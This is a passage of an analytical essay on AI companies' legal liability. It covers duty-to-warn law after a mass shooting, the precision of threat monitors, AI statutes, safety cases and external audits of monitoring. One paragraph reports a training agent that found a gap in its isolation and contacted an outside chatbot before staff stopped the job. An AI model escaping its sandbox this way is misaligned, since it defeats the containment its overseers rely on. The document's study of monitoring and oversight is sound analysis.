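American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The main exception the claimants rely on comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, which California's highest court decided in 1976. A student at Berkeley had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify. The psychologist notified the campus police, who questioned the student and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

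The court held that a therapist who determines that a patient is seriously dangerous, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, has to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient.

OpenAI can argue that it does not treat its users, although some of them confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. Reviewing flagged chats is also not an established profession, so there are no professional standards to show what a reviewer "should" have concluded. Justice Mosk, who agreed with only part of the Tarasoff decision, would have held even therapists liable only if they had actually predicted the violence, not if they merely should have. On his view, a court would have to find out what OpenAI's reviewers actually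 thought.

Whether the victim was identifiable may matter even more. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the same court considered the case of a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so soon after his release. It held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter never named a target to ChatGPT, that decision is a serious obstacle for the claimants. They could reply that calling the police takes far less effort than warning a whole neighbourhood, though the court in Thompson also rejected liability for failing to warn the police.

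Jane Doe v. OpenAI would fit Tarasoff better, if the allegations are true, because an identifiable victim had warned the company herself. According to Edelson's *artificial intelligence*, a page by the claimant's law firm, OpenAI's systems flagged a man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" content and deactivated his account, but a human reviewer restored it. The woman he was stalking then reported him to OpenAI by name. OpenAI promised appropriate action but, she alleges, never followed up.

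### How precise a flag has to be

Psychiatrists told the Tarasoff court that they could not reliably predict violence and tended to overpredict it. The majority replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. So a flag's low precision does not by itself rule out a duty, but it affects what the duty requires.

Suppose that a monitor's flags for planned violence are right one time in 527, and that one genuine threat in 100 would otherwise end in a killing. Suppose also that a death counts in law as a $10 million loss and that telling the police would prevent half of these deaths. Reporting a genuine threat then prevents $50,000 of expected loss. If a trained reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each flag, review costs about $7,900 per genuine threat. Under the Hand formula, the company should have someone review the flags,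 provided the reviewer recognises at least about 16% of the genuine threats.

The company should not send the raw flags to the police. If a mistaken report costs an innocent user $1,000 in distress and lost time, reporting every flag would cost about $526,000 for each genuine threat. On these figures, the company should report a flag only when the chance that the threat is genuine is at least about 2%. After the third automated check, about 8% of the remaining flags would be genuine, which is enough to justify reporting them, though a reviewer should still look first.

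In these terms, an unreviewed flag creates at most a duty to investigate, while a trained reviewer's finding that the threat is credible could create a duty to warn. It therefore matters whether OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral in June 2025. OpenAI required planning to be "credible and imminent", and the attack came eight months later. A threat can be credible without being imminent, so a rule that requires both may exclude people whom the police could still have stopped.

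The claimants would also have to prove causation. British Columbia says that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", but the claimants would have to show that a call probably would have prevented it. Warning the police may not prevent harm. In Tarasoff, they received a warning and let the man go.

### Doing carelessly what one took on

Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on a task that he should recognise as necessary for other people's safety has to perform it with reasonable care, even if he was free not to start. The doctrine does not require a special relationship. In the usual American formulation, he is liable for physical harm caused by his carelessness if that carelessness increased the risk, if he had taken over a duty that somebody else owed the victim, or if the harm occurred because someone relied on him.

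OpenAI took on the task of looking for violent users, but if it merely failed to call the RCMP, it left the people of Tumbler Ridge no worse off than if it had never looked. The claimants therefore need to show that OpenAI made things worse. They could argue that the police and parents did less because they trusted AI companies to report threats, but there is little sign that people in Tumbler Ridge had thought about this. A more plausible argument is that banning the user without reporting her increased the danger by moving her from an account OpenAI had examined to one it did not know about. The claimants would still have to show that she became more dangerous as a result.

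The scope of the promise also matters, because a company that undertakes to report imminent threats has not undertaken to report every worrying conversation. If the reviewers applied OpenAI's threshold carefully, the company did what it had said it would, even if the threshold was bad. Its failure to recognise the returning user may be easier to challenge, because it had a system for that purpose.

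Low precision matters here mostly for deciding whether the company was careless. A company that promises human review and then gives each reviewer thousands of flags a day has not carried out that review with care. But a reviewer who takes a reasonable time and wrongly clears one dangerous user among hundreds of harmless ones may have made only a mistake that careful people make.

### The incentive not to look

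If a company is liable only when it has received a warning, it may be able to reduce its liability by not monitoring its users. Suppose that 100 users each plan to kill one person, and that a company's monitor flags 60 of them. Reviewers report 40 to the police, who stop them all, and wrongly clear the other 20. The company has saved 40 lives, but it faces claims of up to $200 million from the families of the 20 people killed by users it had cleared. Under this rule, a competitor with no monitor would pay nothing, even though all 100 killings would happen.

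Courts created a similar incentive not to review content in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter that it had not reviewed. Four years later a New York court treated Prodigy, a rival that did moderate its message boards, as the publisher of what users wrote there. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that moderate.

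The law treats willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the Supreme Court said that a defendant is willfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. This would cover a manager who sees an alarming summary and orders staff not to open the file, but rarely a company that never installed a monitor, because it has no reason to suspect any particular user.

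A better reply is that negligence law can require a company to have a monitor. Under the rule from the tugboat case, a company that lacks a good and affordable safeguard is careless even if its competitors lack it too, so it can't defend itself by saying it didn't know of the danger. But the "but for" test weakens this reply. Monitoring and review would have saved only 40 of the 100 victims, so all 100 claims fail because no victim can show that they would probably have been saved.

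Some American courts avoid this result in medical cases by awarding damages in proportion to the lost chance. If courts did the same here, the company with no monitor would owe 40% of $1 billion, or $400 million, and monitoring would be the cheaper choice. A regulator could also punish the company for having no monitor, as American authorities punished TD Bank for leaving most of its payments unscreened. The regulator would not have to prove that the lack of a monitor caused a particular death.

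Legislatures can also offer a safe harbor, which protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions. One protects American banks from suits by customers whose payments they report as suspicious. Online services must report child sexual abuse material that they know about but do not have to search for it, and the law limits their liability for reporting. Such protection removes much of the legal risk of looking for danger. But if it protects companies only when they report, it encourages them to report too much. Banks, which risk punishment for a missed report but not for a mistaken one, file millions of reports a year.

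A sensible safe harbor for AI companies would also cover a reviewer's decision not to report, but only if the company had tested its monitor, made sure that trained people promptly read the most serious flags, and recorded the reasons for their decisions. But families like those of the 20 victims would lose their claims against a company that met these conditions.

O'Leary's letter said that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules, and Altman later apologised for not alerting them. Under the US federal rules of evidence, claimants generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, but they can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

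### Privacy and false reports

When a person reviews a flagged conversation, a user's private words are exposed to a stranger. Most of these conversations will be harmless, and many will be about violence, illness or despair. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about how private their chats are (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI also faces suits for doing too little about conversations it had reviewed.

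The two complaints are compatible. A company can tell users plainly when people may read their chats, use automated checks to discard most false flags, and give the remaining flags to a few trained employees. Disclosure does not remove all the harm, since users who know that someone may report them may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some whom it might have persuaded to get help. A dissenting judge in Tarasoff made the same objection about patients and feared that violence would increase as a result.

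False reports can do more damage than a stranger reading a user's chats. Police who arrive at a distressed person's home expecting a gunman may frighten or even shoot him. Large numbers of false reports would also delay work on the real ones. Experts interviewed for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* questioned how far the state should compel private companies to work for it, and warned that rules written after a horrific crime may not prevent the next one. In the United States, a law forcing companies to search users' chats might also make them government agents, whose searches normally need a warrant.

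In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that AI companies should be more open about what they do with flags, rather than make more reports. That would help with the calculation above, because outsiders cannot judge a referral threshold without knowing how many users a company reports and how many of those reports prove justified. It would have helped the people in Tumbler Ridge only if it had led OpenAI to change its threshold in time.

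### The referral rules since Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria before the shooting, according to O'Leary. A case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of the violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. After meeting Canadian ministers in February, the company promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. Bond reports that the company said in April it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so imminence is still part of the test.

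These are promises that OpenAI can change. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, points to a gap in regulation over what AI companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. But in the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to promptly inform the authorities if they learn of anything that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The threat need not be imminent. It is unclear how far the rule applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

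OpenAI may have banned other users whom it would report under its new criteria. Canada's AI minister said the company would review earlier cases and pass any that met the new standard to the RCMP, but OpenAI did not confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The case for reviewing old flags is at least as strong as the case for re-examining a cancer patient's earlier smears, because the company already has the names of the accounts and some of their owners may still be dangerous.

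## What AI statutes and developers' commitments require in place of reading outputs

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a company to review a set share of its outputs or stay below a set rate of harm. Most require companies to have procedures or publish them. A British law on self-driving vehicles comes closest to requiring a result.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly sets | Closest thing to a number |
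|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 14 and 72) | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Process | Two people confirm each biometric match |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Process | Risk limits the developer chooses |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, and keeping to what the developer disclosed | Thresholds the developer chooses |
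| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Thresholds the developer chooses |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Replaced before it took effect | Process (reasonable care) | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the full scheme planned for 2027 | Result | At least as safe as careful, competent drivers |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a system counts as high-risk mainly because of its intended use, in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A general chatbot usually falls outside this class.

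Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system. These requirements address a reviewer's competence and power to change the result, but not the time a reviewer needs. The article generally doesn't require anyone to look at each output, as long as somebody can intervene. However, when software identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border work.

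Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. They must write a monitoring plan proportionate to the risks, but they choose how much to sample, so a company could comply with a fairly poor audit. Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

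The duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes a model is powerful enough to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Several of the largest developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept and explains why.

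OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet the code, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The company must also consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These duties concern catastrophes and do little for someone who receives a wrong drug dose or, like Mark Walters, is falsely accused.

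The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier in some cases to prove that a company's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for liability rules. For now, claimants must rely on each country's negligence law or on the revised Product Liability Directive.

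### California, New York and Colorado

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies mainly to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

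The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose to 1,000 people in separate conversations, each death would be its own incident, so the law's main duties would not cover the danger.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter as a bill than as a law. The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Frontiers. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard close to negligence. The final version dropped that ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It closely follows California's law, but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It also puts the new oversight office inside the Department of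 Financial Services, whose rules on testing banks' monitoring systems could serve as a model for stricter AI duties.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care", a term from negligence law, to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The act would have presumed that a company took such care if it met listed requirements, which for deployers included a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026.

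The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and imposes no general duty of reasonable care. Companies must tell people when an automated tool influences an important decision, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. But review on request helps only those who ask for it, and Cigna expected just 5% of its patients to appeal.

### A careful and competent person

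The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. This is a stricter test than matching the average driver, since drunk and exhausted drivers raise the average death rate. The test applies to how safely the vehicles drive in general, whereas the Rhode Island bill mentioned earlier would compare each harmful act with what a person should have done.

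The British approach could give an audit a target. Suppose careful pharmacists give a dangerous dose in one answer in 10,000. If people read 30,000 of a chatbot's dose answers and found none dangerous, the company could say with 95% confidence that its chatbot does no worse than the pharmacists. The reading would cost about $10,000. A chatbot only slightly safer than the pharmacists would probably fail that test, and the company would need a larger sample to show that it does no worse. Somebody would also have to measure the pharmacists' error rate using the same definition of a dangerous dose.

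Matching a careful person still should not be enough. A chatbot that answered ten million dose questions a day with the pharmacists' error rate would give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. If a cheap monitor could stop 600 of them, the Hand formula would require using it, however well the chatbot compared with people. The comparison is also hard when no person does the same job, such as talking to a lonely user for six hours overnight.

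Comparing error rates between agents and people works better when the agents take over work that a company's staff already did, such as paying invoices, because the company may have records of the staff's mistakes. But an average error rate doesn't show whether many mistakes happen at once. A thousand copies of one agent might all accept the same forged invoice on the same morning, which a thousand clerks would rarely do.

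### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long used them. A company can complete a checklist by recording that it ran its tests, but in a safety case it must explain why the results support the conclusion. A small safety case for drug doses might read as follows.

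1. The claim is that fewer than one dose answer in 100,000 reaches a user with a dose above the label's maximum.
2. The argument is that the model makes this mistake at most once in 10,000 answers and that a monitor catches at least nine mistakes in ten.
3. The evidence is a clean sample of 30,000 answers and a test of the monitor on known mistakes.
4. The assumptions are that future questions resemble the sample, that the graders can recognise an overdose, and that the monitor catches this model's mistakes as reliably as it caught those in the test.

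A critic would attack the last assumption, which a company that simply multiplied the two rates might never have written down.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on the most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company already uses from training to release.

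OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If the evidence falls short, the company may stop the training or withhold the model. It relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. It monitors all use of its frontier models in research and by staff, but only "most" use overall. OpenAI says research needs tight controls partly because huge numbers of actions go ahead without anyone checking each one, a reason that applies equally to released models.

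On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This doesn't reduce the time staff take to give the order, so a safety case should also include evidence of how quickly they decide.

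A safety case can be worthless if its writers assume the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The air force had a recently completed safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors, partly because the people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if its last model caused no known disaster.

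### The White House commitments and two draft bills

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as "morally binding" and possibly a step towards legislation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the December dates the companies agreed on.

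- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording covers an agent breaking into a computer but not a chatbot giving bad advice. The published commitments also don't require the auditor to measure how often anything goes wrong.

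Two draft bills in Congress deal with liability. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This clause seems to fit an agent that hacks a stranger's bank account on its own initiative, but it fits less well when a user acts on a wrong answer or commits violence, as at Tumbler Ridge. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

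### Should compliance protect a company from negligence claims?

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Courts often treat a company's violation of a safety law as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, provided the law was meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred. Because SB 53 is about catastrophes, someone injured by a single wrong answer would probably gain little by proving a violation.

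A legislature can make compliance a full defence. California's SB 813, a bill from 2025, would have shielded developers that met standards set by third parties. Companies have good reason to want such a defence, because a jury that sees one child's death and not the billion harmless answers may decide in hindsight that the missing precaution was obvious. A company that knows the standard in advance can also budget for it, which matters most to small developers that can't afford years of litigation.

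A liability shield can also persuade companies to accept stricter rules. Kierans and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for American nuclear accidents, as a model for encouraging AI developers to document their safety work and have a federal body certify it.

Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be careful about granting such protection. Courts can judge a new danger case by case while regulators are still updating their rules, and companies will find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Liability also gives a company a reason to do more than the rules require. AI Frontiers points to a practical problem as well, a shortage of qualified independent auditors to verify compliance.

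The current laws would also be a poor basis for a liability shield. Each developer writes its own framework under SB 53, so protecting developers that follow their frameworks would let them set their own standard of care.

The US Supreme Court has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared only as equivalent to an older one. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), it blocked a patient's negligence claims over a heart catheter because the agency had approved the device after a full safety review. A full review took about 1,200 hours, and an equivalence review about 20. Both decisions interpreted a federal statute that overrides some state rules on devices, and no such statute exists for AI. But the distinction is sensible, because a court has more reason to defer to a regulator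 that has examined the danger.

A fair liability shield for AI would therefore cover only harms that an independent party had measured. If an auditor confirmed that fewer than one in 100,000 answers about drug doses were dangerous, and a regulator had accepted that rate, the company could use the finding to defend itself against a claim about an overdose but not one about a suicide. The claimant should still be able to challenge that defence by showing that the mix of requests had changed since the audit, or that the company had ignored a cheap improvement.

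### Can a company's own promises be used against it?

Developers also publish their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of these policies share, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. For example, OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy models with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

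A claimant can argue that such a promise proves the company foresaw the danger and considered the precaution practical. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts ask what was reasonable and not just what was common, as in the tugboat case. A company that advertises a safeguard but doesn't run it also gains unearned trust. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but the penalty gives an injured person no damages.

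The argument against making companies' own commitments legally binding minimums is that companies would promise less. In Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that it could treat the store's safety manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may choose rules stricter than the law requires. OpenAI describes some of its internal practices as going beyond current legal requirements. If courts turned each of these into a legal minimum, OpenAI's lawyers would advise it to stop publishing them or to word them more vaguely, with terms like "sufficiently".

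Courts would do better to admit the promise as evidence without treating it as the standard. If a company promised to review urgent flags within an hour and took two days, the promise shows that an hour was feasible, and the jury can decide whether two days was careless. A promise should count for more when somebody relied on it or it was part of a contract, like Cigna's promise that a medical director would decide. A company that promised nothing still owes reasonable care, so it should not be in a better position than one that made a promise.

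### Checking the claims from outside

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company monitors its traffic as it claims. Kierans and colleagues write that safety claims are verified largely by the developers themselves and the evaluators they hire.

In November 2026, OpenAI offered somewhat more access by inviting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far more limited than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the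 company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Access to staff matters because they may know about a weakness that the official results leave out, as U.S. Bank's employees knew about the problem with its alert limits.

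Outsiders can test part of a monitor without the company's help by sending requests that it should block, much as the European Commission used mystery shoppers to test Temu. These tests don't show what share of traffic the monitor scores or what staff do with its flags. An auditor with access to company records could check coverage fairly easily. AI companies bill API customers by the token, so the auditor could compare the number of tokens billed with the number the monitor scored. The auditor could then draw a random sample from the billing records instead of from a list the monitoring team prepared.
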